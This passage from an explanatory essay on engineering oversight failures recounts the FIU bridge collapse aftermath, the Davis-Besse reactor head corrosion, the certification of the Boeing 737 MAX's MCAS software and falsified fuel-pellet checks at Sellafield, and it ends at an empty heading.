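FIGG's engineer of record told investigators that tightening the rods did not change the design, because it only returned the span to its "pre-existing condition" in the yard. On this view, it needed no peer review. The NTSB disagreed, and the physical evidence supports the NTSB. The span now rested on different supports, the cracks had grown greatly, and the upper part of the joint had shifted north. Tightening the rods could not reverse that damage. FIGG's plans also did not include this step, so it was a new manipulation of the loads and should have had an independent review.

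FIGG also insisted that the bridge had redundancy because the concrete contained many steel rods and tendons. The NTSB accepted that the steel provided some internal redundancy, but if a whole member failed, the load had no other route to the supports. FIGG should therefore have increased its design loads by at least 5%, though even that would not have prevented the collapse, because the joint was so much weaker than the rules required.

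Construction did contribute one weakness. FIGG calculated the strength assuming that workers would roughen the hardened deck to a depth of a quarter of an inch before casting the members on top, but they did not do this under members 11 and 12. State specifications called for roughening, but FIGG's drawings specified the quarter-inch depth only at other joints. FHWA also assumed a roughened surface when it calculated 1,130 kips, so the missed roughening cannot explain the shortfall. In tests, the concrete and steel met their specifications.

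### Changes since the collapse

In July 2019 Florida passed a law requiring FDOT to review the design plans for any part of a transport project on, under or over its land, whoever pays for it. FDOT also drafted guidance that would let it reject designs that do not meet its standards and would require project staff to tell it immediately about any question of closing a road for safety. How much the law helps depends on how thorough the review is. FDOT had already reviewed FIU's plans at several stages, and another review without calculations would probably have missed the same error.

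In October 2019, the NTSB made more specific recommendations. It asked FDOT to make peer reviewers of unusual bridges check the calculations for the forces at every joint, and prove their qualifications before certifying anything. It also wanted agreements with local bodies such as FIU to require those in charge to close the bridge and the road beneath it as soon as structural cracks appear, and to support the bridge's full weight. Its recommendations to FHWA and the national association of state highway officials concerned the design of concrete bridges, including better estimates of sliding forces and guidance on redundancy. They did not include new federal rules for peer review.

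The NTSB does not decide liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers later commented on the recommendations in ASCE's *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*. The committee stressed the importance of defining roles and responsibilities, but it did not investigate the collapse. A new footbridge over the same road is under construction, and Luzula (2026) reports in *Awaited FIU pedestrian bridge due for April use* that it should be in use in the first half of 2027.

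The 2019 recommendations left the commercial arrangement largely unchanged. Reviewers would have to check the joints, but the recommendations set no minimum fee or time for this, and the designer could still choose and pay the firm that reviews its work.

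## Davis-Besse: inspections that relied on the same mistaken belief

For about a decade, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the industry and the NRC all mistakenly believed that boric acid left behind by leaking reactor water would do little harm to hot steel, and that inspectors would notice a leak well before it caused serious damage. All three had chances to judge for themselves, whereas the four organisations at the Florida bridge relied on one firm's judgement that the cracks were safe.

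On 5 March 2002, while the plant was shut down for refuelling, a crew was repairing a cracked nozzle, one of 69 tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, known as the vessel head. As the crew withdrew the cutting machine, the nozzle tipped over, though the steel lid should have held it upright. Beside it, workers found a cavity with an area of 20 to 30 square inches that went through the lid's full thickness of 6.63 inches. Only a stainless steel liner less than a third of an inch thick still held in the reactor's water, which runs at about 2,150 pounds per square inch. The liner was meant to resist corrosion, not to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

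The main accounts are the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (September 2002) and *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) by GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO reports a preliminary NRC estimate that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, less than the two years between refuelling shutdowns. If the liner had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water. If the emergency systems had then failed too, the core would probably have melted.

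### From a crack to a cavity

The cooling water in reactors of this type contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that resists general corrosion but can slowly crack under stress in hot water. A crack through a nozzle's wall lets water leak onto the head. The head is carbon steel, which boric acid can corrode, and the liner protects only its inner face.

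The damage depends on whether the acid dries. Most escaping water flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals that barely corrode steel. Engineers expected dry crystals at Davis-Besse because the head was hotter than 500°F when the reactor was running. But if some of the water stays liquid, evaporation concentrates the acid and makes it far more corrosive. GAO's consultants explained that this wet acid can lie against the metal beneath a dry crust, and an inspector looking from above sees only the crust.

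Most of the damage probably came from a leak through a long crack in nozzle 3. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later estimated the leak at 0.025 gallons per minute. The licence allowed forty times as much leakage from unidentified sources. It prohibited any leak through the vessel itself, but the plant's instruments could not reliably distinguish such a small leak from others.

### Assurances that went in a circle

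In 1991 a nozzle at Bugey, a French plant, cracked and leaked. The NRC had groups of American reactor owners assess the risk at their own plants. The group for reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, including Davis-Besse, reported in May 1993 that it expected cracks to run along a nozzle, not around it, so the nozzle would not break off. It recognised that a leak could corrode the head, but predicted that the corrosion would take six years to exceed engineering code limits and that a large deposit of boric acid would reveal the leak. The group assumed, but never checked, that plants would repair leaks from the flanges, the bolted joints above the head, and clean the head at each refuelling.

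The NRC accepted the industry's conclusions that November. Its staff realised that a plant might run with a leak too small for inspectors to notice. They therefore recommended closer visual inspections and suggested more sensitive leak detectors, but required neither.

The NRC relied on the plants' own programs for controlling boric acid corrosion, which it had requested in 1988. These included walkdowns, in which staff looked for deposits on and around equipment. NRC auditors had rated Davis-Besse's program satisfactory by 1990, mainly after reading documents and talking to staff. They recommended formal training and better records, but the NRC never checked whether the plant had followed these recommendations. In 1991 the agency issued an optional procedure for inspecting such programs. NRC inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and never at Davis-Besse. The agency cancelled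 it in 2001 because inspectors used it so rarely.

In March 1994 a Davis-Besse engineer questioned whether the plant had properly addressed the recommendation for closer inspections. Two months later the plant dismissed the concern, saying its existing inspections were sufficient and acceptable to the NRC. So the owners' group relied on the plant's inspections, the NRC relied on the owners' group's analysis, and the plant relied on the NRC's acceptance. None of them had tested whether the inspections could find a leaking nozzle in time.

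### What the plant's inspectors saw

Staff examined the head with a camera through 18 openings around the edge, each five inches by seven. In 1996 an engineer reported that they could see only 50–60% of the head. Larger openings would have helped, but the plant cancelled a proposal for them in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then postponed it at least 11 times. Some staff thought it acceptable to leave deposits near the centre because they expected the outer nozzles to crack first. A study published by the NRC in 1994 had indicated that the outer nozzles were no more likely to crack than those near the centre.

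Staff found boric acid on the reactor head during the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000, and more of it was red or brown each time. On a videotape from 2000, people describe "mountains" of it, and the camera gets stuck. The plant's procedure required staff to remove the deposits and evaluate any corrosion. Crews cleaned what they could reach but left acid near the centre, and the plant restarted. Staff took nearly three years to close the 1996 report of rust-coloured deposits, and they closed it partly because they assumed dry acid would not corrode the head.

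Quality assurance was another layer of checking, but its auditors relied on a written report. They praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head in 2000 without having looked at the head, the cleaning or the videotapes.

The mistaken belief made it seem safe to stop cleaning, but it was not the only reason the plant left the acid in place. The plant's engineering budget had fallen by almost 60% after adjusting for inflation between 1991 and 2001, and one manager told the task force that the schedule had influenced the decision not to finish cleaning.

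### Signs that nobody combined

Signs of a leak also appeared elsewhere in the containment building. The table lists the main signs, the explanations that staff accepted, and the evidence that should have made them doubt those explanations.

| Sign | Explanation at the time | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Boric acid on the head in 1996, 1998 and 2000 | Leaks from the flanges above | Staff found no flange leaks in 1996 and only minor ones in 1998 |
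| Unidentified leakage rose from about 0.06 to 0.8 gallons per minute | A leaking relief valve | After the 1999 repair, leakage stayed at 0.15–0.25 |
| Boric acid clogged the building's air coolers, which needed 28 cleanings from late 1998 to May 2001 | The same valve, or the flanges | Eleven of the cleanings came after the repair |
| Rust collected in the radiation monitors' filters from May 1999 | None; the source remained unknown | A laboratory suggested a very small steam leak |

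Plant staff mostly treated the symptoms. Cleaning the coolers became routine. Staff also installed air filters in the building and changed where the radiation monitors drew their air. The monitors then clogged less often, but may have become worse at detecting leaks, which was their purpose.

The NRC's resident inspectors, who are based at the plant, knew most or all of this by the spring of 2000. They knew that plant staff could not find the source of the leakage, that carbon steel was corroding somewhere in the building, and that boric acid kept appearing on the head. The NRC's task force concluded that someone who put these facts together could have identified leaking nozzles.

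Each sign had seemed manageable by itself. Leakage was below the limit, and the owner offered plausible explanations. The senior resident inspector learned of the deposits in 2000 but did not tell his supervisor. He had reviewed the plant's corrosion program favourably the year before and expected staff to deal with the problem. In 2001 a visiting NRC team chose which of the plant's problem reports to examine from a list of short summaries. The team did not select one report whose summary mentioned boric acid leaking from the openings, but not its red-brown colour or estimated volume of 15 gallons.

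The NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer and was concentrating on troubled plants nearby. In 1999 its inspectors spent 1,422 hours on Davis-Besse, compared with a regional average of 2,558 for single-reactor sites. More hours might not have exposed the problem, because plants typically write several hundred problem reports a month and NRC officials told GAO that the vessel head was "not on the radar screen". The connection is much easier to see in a four-row table than it would have been among thousands of reports. Still, the plant's own records were enough to cast doubt on the flange explanation.

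### Seven more weeks

In spring 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. These cracks are more dangerous than lengthwise ones because they can break a nozzle off. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a shutdown planned for the end of March 2002.

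The NRC thought Davis-Besse probably had cracked and leaking nozzles, and drafted an order to shut it down. It dropped the order after FirstEnergy agreed to shut the reactor down by 16 February, lower the operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke off. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". The agency later learned that the operator would have had other duties.

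In making the decision, NRC staff considered whether a nozzle would break off in those seven weeks, but not whether a leak had corroded the head. They estimated a 1-in-50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of cooling water, and a 1-in-370 chance that such a loss would damage the core. Together, these give a chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year, more than five times the increase in risk at which the NRC would generally refuse a change to a plant's licence. For the seven weeks, the NRC put the added chance of core damage at about 1 in 200,000. Its officials later disputed that they had used this figure, although it appears in the agency's December 2002 assessment. They also said the risk was acceptable for so short a period. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion, and too uncertain to have much value.

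FirstEnergy's evidence also made the head look better than it was. NRC staff saw still images of nozzles clear of heavy deposits, but not the videotape from 2000. A former manager said he had told the staff that some acid remained. The staff questioned the company about its past inspections but did not review the records. The task force thought that reviewing them might have exposed the problem a few months earlier.

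### A belief that looking could not test

Experiments had already contradicted the belief. In a 1987 industry study, concentrated boric acid corroded steel at up to four inches a year at temperatures like those on a reactor head. At that rate, the acid would go through the head at Davis-Besse in about 20 months, possibly between one refuelling inspection and the next. Tests that simulated nozzle leaks gave similar rates, even for leaks too small for the plants' detection systems to measure directly. Some people in the NRC knew these results, but most of the staff did not appreciate them.

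More inspections of the same kind could not have settled the matter, because the boric acid crusts that inspectors expected from a harmless flange leak above would also appear if a nozzle was leaking and the steel underneath was dissolving. Another inspector with the same camera and the same belief would probably have reached the same conclusion. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, this is an error with a difficulty close to 1. It could also be called a common-cause failure, with the belief as the shared cause. Testing the belief required exposing the metal or examining the nozzles with a method that did not depend on a visible leak.

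After the leak at Bugey, French regulators worried about corrosion of the head as well as broken nozzles. They made operators remove the insulation and look at the head at every refuelling, and test nozzles with electric currents even where there was no sign of cracking. NRC staff knew of the French experience, but many did not know why the French had responded this way. In the early 1990s, the NRC and the American industry generally considered the French experience not directly applicable to American plants.

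France and Sweden also installed more sensitive leak monitors, but it is unclear how much these would have helped at Davis-Besse. The NRC told GAO that the monitors cannot detect the small leaks typical of cracked nozzles, but the agency's own 1994 study had reported that one type could detect a leak of 0.001 gallons per minute, far less than the estimated leak at nozzle 3.

In 2001, nobody had seen the steel under the crust, and the NRC did not fully understand when acid on a hot reactor head would stay wet or how fast it would then corrode the steel. But the NRC knew that boric acid had corroded the heads of two other American reactors in 1987, and that all six other reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox had cracked nozzles.

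Some of the plant's staff even knew what the colour of the deposits meant. In 1998 boric acid had dissolved one nut on a valve at Davis-Besse and almost dissolved another. In May 2001 an engineer from the plant told an industry workshop that staff had failed to recognise red-brown deposits as a sign of major corrosion, and ended with a slide that read "May your boric acid always be white!" At the time, the plant was still running with red-brown deposits on its reactor head.

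### Causes, criticism and changes

The NRC's task force concluded that the damage was preventable and gave three causes. The NRC, the plant's operator and the industry had not properly reviewed and acted on experience at other reactors. The operator had not given safety problems enough attention. And the NRC had assessed the plant without combining the information it had.

The task force made 51 recommendations. Some called for the NRC to check that plants do what they or their owners' groups have promised, instead of relying on assurances. Others called for training inspectors about boric acid, encouraging inspections of bare metal, and deciding whether plants needed detectors for much smaller leaks.

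By March 2004 the NRC had carried out 21 of them. GAO thought severe corrosion of another vessel head was unlikely any time soon, but warned that the NRC could miss a different problem. It believed the agency still lacked good ways to spot declining safety at a plant early, decide when to shut a plant down, and tell whether its reforms had worked.

The NRC replied that the report lacked balance, and that a regulator must rely heavily on plants for complete and accurate information. It rejected two of GAO's five recommendations, saying that it already had enough guidance on shutdowns and that looking for early signs of decline in a plant's operations would amount to managing the plant. GAO answered that it wanted the NRC to analyse changes in performance, not tell plants how to run themselves.

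The NRC's point about information is partly valid for late 2001, when FirstEnergy's pictures made conditions look better than they were. But it does not explain the earlier years, when the NRC's own inspectors knew about the rust, the clogged coolers and the unexplained leakage.

Repairs and replacement power cost FirstEnergy about $640 million before Davis-Besse restarted in 2004. The company also paid more than $5 million in NRC fines and $28 million in a Justice Department settlement. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, the agency has since changed how it reviews plants' safety culture, so that it can recognise sooner when a plant is not putting safety first. It also strengthened its requirements for inspecting parts that are prone to cracking. After the new inspections, many plants replaced their vessel heads with ones that use more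 crack-resistant alloys.

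## Boeing 737 MAX: automation certified on a wrong assumption about pilots

The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX also rested on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction in new flight-control software within seconds. Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), both made this assumption, but nobody had tested it properly. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, false readings from one sensor caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly.

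The two official accident reports are *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), and *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines how the FAA approved the design. The FAA convened the review panel, which included experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

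### How one sensor could bring down the plane

The MAX is a 737 with larger engines, which Boeing had to mount further forward. These engines changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Certification rules do not allow the controls to become lighter as a plane approaches a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like earlier 737s that their pilots would need no simulator training.

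Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activates only when a pilot is flying by hand, the flaps are up and the angle of attack is high. The pilot can resist by pulling back on the control column or using switches on the control wheel to move the stabiliser back (trimming). Two cut-out switches disconnect the stabiliser's electric drive, leaving the pilots to move it by turning a wheel by hand.

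The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor gave a false high reading, events could unfold as follows:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
2. The pilot pulled back on the column and then trimmed the nose up.
3. Trimming reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot stopped, MCAS started again.
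4. If the pilot had reversed only part of the first movement, the second began from a worse position.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. The captain countered MCAS about 20 times in just over five minutes, then handed control to the first officer without telling him how much trimming the plane needed. The table shows the next 47 seconds. Lower numbers mean the stabiliser is pushing the nose down harder.

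| Seconds | Movement | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 3.4 (from 5.4) |
| 8 | First officer trims for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 15 | MCAS, about 3 seconds, then first officer for 1 second | 2.9 |
| 19 | First officer, 4 more seconds | 3.4 |
| 27 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 43 | MCAS, 4 seconds | 0.3 |

By the end the first officer was pulling with a force of 103 pounds. The certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, and only for a short time.

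The Ethiopian crew got further with the emergency procedure. Their left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one never exceeded 15.3. After MCAS had activated twice, the first officer suggested using the cut-out switches and the captain agreed. The third activation therefore did not move the stabiliser, but it was already at 2.3 units, down from 4.6 before MCAS first acted. The engines stayed near take-off power, and the plane exceeded its speed limit of 340 knots. The first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. After pulling hard for about two and a half minutes, the crew apparently switched the electric drive back on and trimmed briefly. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the plane dived.

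### Boeing's hazard analysis

In 2012 Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. At that stage MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic", which covers failures that prevent a safe landing and must be almost impossible. Engineers normally have to trace which component failures could cause an event, and how likely they are, if it falls in the two highest categories. A major hazard did not require this analysis, and Boeing did not do it.

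The rating depended on how pilots would respond. In line with FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the movement, counter it without unusual skill or strength, promptly trim away any heavy force on the column, and follow memorised emergency procedures. On these assumptions, a false activation meant extra work for the crew rather than the possible loss of the plane. Counting the crew as a safeguard therefore made a single sensor seem acceptable. It also meant that Boeing did not have to do the analysis that, according to KNKT, could have exposed the danger of relying on that sensor.

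Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots experienced none of the other alarms that such a fault sets off. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each movement.

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit there to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original figure. It kept the "major" rating, reasoning that false activation was more dangerous at high speed, where the limit had barely changed. KNKT's report describes a simulator evaluation that rated the full low-speed movement "minor", but concludes elsewhere that Boeing never simulated a movement of 2.5 degrees.

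Boeing also did a separate analysis of single and multiple failures. The NRC's *Boeing 737 Crashes* (2022), a study of what nuclear regulators could learn from the accidents, notes that Boeing considered including a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing left this case out because it thought certain combinations of failures were more severe. But one sensor is much more likely to fail than two at once, and the case Boeing considered less severe turned out to be deadly.

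### What the reviewers saw

US law allows the FAA to delegate approval work to a manufacturer's employees. An FAA office of 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees with this authority, according to figures from the Transportation Department's inspector general that the NRC cites. These employees knew the product far better than outsiders could, but they worked for the company whose design they were approving. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs that some of them had come under undue pressure.

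The panel objected that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. It did not object to delegation itself, which is common around the world. The FAA is supposed to stay directly involved in critical or novel features, but it let Boeing handle the certification of MCAS. Boeing's modest hazard rating probably made that decision easier, so one reviewer's mistake also affected how closely the next reviewer looked.

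FAA engineers received documents about MCAS, but the information was scattered, and nobody had evaluated the system as a whole. Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as the design changed. Some of the engineers had little experience with important technical aspects of the MAX. Nobody had selected MCAS for tests of how pilots would cope with it.

The rules for modified aircraft narrowed the review further. Boeing certified the MAX as a new version of a design first approved in 1967, so reviewers concentrated on what had changed and what those changes affected. The rules did not cover the angle-of-attack sensors' effect on MCAS, because the sensors had not changed and MCAS did not affect them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that reviewers also examine anything that affects a change. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the existing rules when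 they treated the MAX as a modified aircraft, so stricter compliance would not have closed this gap.

A separate FAA board assessed what training pilots would need. The draft operating manual had described MCAS, but the description was removed during certification. The board was therefore not fully aware of the system and could not properly judge whether pilots needed training on it.

Reviews by several foreign regulators added less checking than one might expect. Indonesia sent a team to Boeing's site near Seattle from 3 to 12 April 2017, a month after the FAA approved the plane. Boeing presented its systems, including MCAS, and the team discussed certification using FAA papers. Indonesia added nine items of its own, on subjects such as bilingual signs and emergency landings on water, but none had a title about flight controls. Malaysia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates carried out similar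 reviews at the same time. Indonesia's team had little chance of finding an error that Boeing and the FAA had both missed, because it was working from their presentation and papers.

### Three seconds

Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight within three seconds. The guidance was roughly right for their first reaction. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. But pulling did not stop MCAS, which ran for ten seconds before he began to trim. The second time MCAS activated, he took eight seconds to trim.

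Working out what was wrong took much longer. A different crew had flown the same plane from Bali to Jakarta the previous evening, with the same faulty sensor. They needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, even though an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned them that the plane was diving. The captain then used the cut-out switches to disconnect the electric drive. When he reconnected it a few minutes later, MCAS resumed, so he disconnected the drive again for the rest of the flight.

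The three-second figure also appears in FAA guidance on autopilot failures, but for a different purpose. During a climb or cruise, recovery should not begin until at least three seconds after the pilot recognises the failure. This delay tests whether the plane remains controllable if the pilot is slow. It is not evidence that a surprised crew will diagnose the problem correctly in that time.

Boeing had its own warning in 2012. In a simulator session that year, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee.

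### Alarms from the same fault

Besides affecting MCAS, the faulty sensor set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and led to warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. A stall warning normally calls for lowering the nose, which MCAS was already pushing down too far. The Lion Air first officer spent more than a minute finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed and was still working through it when MCAS activated again. Air traffic controllers, who did not know this was an emergency, gave the crew eight heading changes.

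Boeing had treated the crew as a backup if MCAS malfunctioned, but the fault that triggered MCAS also set off alarms that made the problem harder for the crew to diagnose. This is a common-cause failure in which one of the safeguards is human. A simulator test without those alarms tested pilots on an easier problem than the one they would face. The Lion Air pilots fought the automation throughout and had never learned that it existed, so automation bias does not explain that crash well.

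An alert that warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree could also have helped. Boeing had intended it to work on every MAX, but it did not work on planes without an optional display, including Lion Air's. Boeing discovered this after certification, decided that the alert was not necessary for safety, and planned to fix the fault later. According to the NRC, the FAA learned of the fault only after the Lion Air crash.

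### The case against the mechanics and pilots

The Lion Air accident also involved serious failures outside Boeing and the FAA. The plane had displayed faulty airspeed and altitude readings for days. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* recounts that a mechanic in Bali replaced the left sensor with one that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The installation test should have revealed a 21-degree error. The mechanic said the sensor had passed, but he had not recorded the readings, and the photographs he offered as proof came from another plane.

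The crew that flew the plane to Jakarta reported the airspeed and altitude warnings, but not the stick shaker or their use of the cut-out switches. Their captain filed a safety report that night, and Lion Air's safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash. The accident crew did not discuss the previous faults before take-off and coordinated poorly in the air. Both pilots' training records noted weaknesses, including in the captain's teamwork and the first officer's handling of the plane.

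KNKT identified nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, and addressed recommendations to the airline, its maintenance company, the repair shop, Boeing and the FAA. It judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, and Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) treats this as KNKT's main criticism.

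The investigators of the Ethiopian crash disagreed more openly. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that Ethiopia gave the repeated MCAS activations as the probable cause. The NTSB, which took part because the plane was American-built, argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. BEA's French summary, *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, also lists inappropriate crew actions. Ethiopia left the American comments out of its final report, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

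The American criticism has some merit. Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash, and the crew let the plane fly too fast. But the pilots had received only written instructions, without formal training, and a crew under pressure may not carry out a procedure even when it could save the plane. Of the three crews that flew with a faulty sensor, only one recovered. Three flights are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result is hard to reconcile with treating the crew as a dependable safeguard.

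Poor maintenance cannot account for both accidents either. The NTSB concluded that the sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft lost its vane after hitting an object, most likely a bird. Bird strikes are an ordinary hazard of flying that better maintenance cannot prevent.

### The redesign and the new law

Boeing changed MCAS so that it stays off if its two sensors disagree, since the software cannot determine which is right. MCAS also now responds only once to a false reading and never moves the stabiliser so far that a pilot cannot overcome it with the column. These limits matter because both sensors could still be wrong in the same way. Before the plane returned to service, the FAA (2022) reviewed seven safety issues, including the faults in MCAS, pilots' ability to recognise and respond to a failure, the missing sensor alert, and maintenance procedures.

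In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law still let manufacturers' employees act on the FAA's behalf, but it gave the FAA a say in which employees could do so and introduced penalties for putting undue pressure on them. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. In 2024, as the law required, the FAA ordered manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, formal processes for finding and controlling hazards. Manufacturers have about three years to comply, so these systems are still being phased in as of 2026. The law makes it harder for a regulator to remain unaware of a system like MCAS, but the regulator could still accept a wrong assumption about the pilots who use it.

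### Lessons for nuclear plants

Nuclear plants are replacing older controls with digital ones, so the NRC had a team compare the MAX findings with the agency's rules. The team found no significant gaps. However, the NRC was assessing itself using other organisations' reports, and the team acknowledged that it had no expertise in certifying aircraft and found detailed technical comparison difficult.

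The team recommended that specialists in digital controls and in human performance challenge each other's assumptions while they review a design, and pass their concerns on to the inspectors who see the equipment installed. Because Boeing had left a single faulty sensor out of the failures it analyzed, the team also recommended guidance on how to tell whether the failures chosen for analysis are the worst ones.

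The team also warned that the available records cover only a small fraction of digital failures and do not show how often such failures occur. A reviewer therefore has little basis for estimating a new system's reliability or how often an operator will have to step in.

The NRC has no direct equivalent of the FAA's delegation program, but plant owners make most digital changes without its prior approval. They may do so if they judge that a change adds no more than minimal risk and creates no new kind of malfunction. The NRC can inspect these changes afterwards, and the team wanted it to focus on those that matter most for safety. As with MCAS, the organisation making the change is the first to judge how much outside scrutiny it needs.

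## Sellafield fuel pellets: a manual check behind an automatic one

Some workers at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, stopped doing a manual check that backed up an automatic one. Unlike the Lion Air pilots, who had never heard of the software they were backing up, the Sellafield workers knew about the automatic check.

British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a state-owned company, made mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which contains both uranium and plutonium, at a small plant called the MOX Demonstration Facility. A machine measured the diameter of every fuel pellet, and workers then measured a sample by hand. In 1999 BNFL discovered that workers had sometimes copied old measurements instead of making new ones. There was no accident, and people still disagree about whether any bad pellets got through.

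The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), then Britain's nuclear safety regulator, published its investigation in February 2000. *Mixed Oxide Nuclear Fuel (MOX)*, a briefing published two months later by the UK Parliament's science office (POST), summarises the findings. The most detailed criticism of them is *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000), which the Japanese campaign group Green Action wrote with Greenpeace.

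### What each measurement could catch

The plant pressed the powdered oxides into cylinders about a centimetre across, fired them in a furnace, ground them to size and sealed them in metal tubes. A pellet that is too wide will not fit its tube, and one that is too narrow can move around and may cause the tube to collapse. A cracked tube releases radioactive material. Kansai Electric, the Japanese utility in the case, wanted every diameter within 0.0125 millimetres of the target.

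An automatic laser gauge measured each pellet at three points, and a gate rejected any pellet with a reading outside the limits. BNFL put the gauge's accuracy at 0.002 millimetres. After a visual inspection, workers took 200 pellets from each lot of 3,000 to 4,000, measured them by hand and typed the results into a spreadsheet. POST describes this as an extra check that the customer had specified.

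The laser could pick out a single bad pellet among thousands, which the sample would usually miss. If one pellet in 1,000 is the wrong size, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including a bad one. If one in 100 is wrong, the chance rises to 87%. The sample was therefore better suited to finding faults that affect an entire lot, including errors in the laser measurement. If the laser gauge reads slightly low for every pellet, measuring all of them won't reveal the error, but a person using a different instrument might notice it.

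According to Green Action, two of the organisations involved in the German orders, the fuel contractor Siemens and the inspection body TÜV, regarded the laser as a production step that sorted pellets, not as quality control. They believed only the sample could prove that a lot met the specification.

### Copied data sheets

The earliest case that BNFL acknowledged dates from 1996 and involved German fuel. The energy minister, Helen Liddell, told Parliament that someone had accidentally deleted one lot's sample measurements after the lot had passed (Hansard, 2000). Workers replaced them with figures from an earlier lot. On this account, they had done the check and were only repairing the record. But the episode also showed that a data sheet could get through with measurements from other pellets.

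Later, workers skipped the measuring. *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry* (Thorne, 2012) describes them copying old spreadsheets and changing the lot and batch numbers. The NII found that four of the plant's five shifts were involved to some extent.

On 20 August 1999 a member of the quality-control team noticed that the figures for successive lots looked too similar. Plant managers learned of this five days later, and on 3 September a worker admitted copying figures. BNFL told the NII on 10 September, the day the Independent newspaper said it was planning a story, and stopped production two days later.

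BNFL first estimated that 11 lots had false data. Within a week the number had doubled to 22, out of 193 lots in a consignment that had not yet left Sellafield (Connor, 1999, *Now Sellafield admits to 22 faked nuclear safety checks*). BNFL insisted that an earlier consignment, by then nearing Japan, had no false data.

Outsiders soon found reasons to doubt this. A Japanese professor working for campaigners found that 68 of the 200 pellets sampled from one lot in the shipment had exactly the same measurements as the same-numbered pellets in the previous lot, according to *BNFL hit by claims that it faked tests on atom fuel* (Boggan, 1999). By mid-December BNFL had identified three suspect lots in the delivered fuel, the environmental news service edie reported, and the NII told Japanese officials that four of the eight fuel assemblies were affected. The World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan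 source, gives the NII's eventual count as 31 lots, which would be about 8% of the 392 made for Kansai's Takahama plant.

The true number may be higher. The NII relied mainly on a statistical search for copied figures, which missed one of the lots in Japan because someone had pasted a block of numbers into a different part of the sheet. Kansai instead compared each lot's hand measurements with its laser measurements and identified 16 lots where the two distributions were especially different. Kansai also found that when a sampled pellet was outside the limits, workers had turned it through 90 degrees to get an acceptable reading. This involved no copying, but it made the check less likely to reject the lot.

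### Why people stopped measuring

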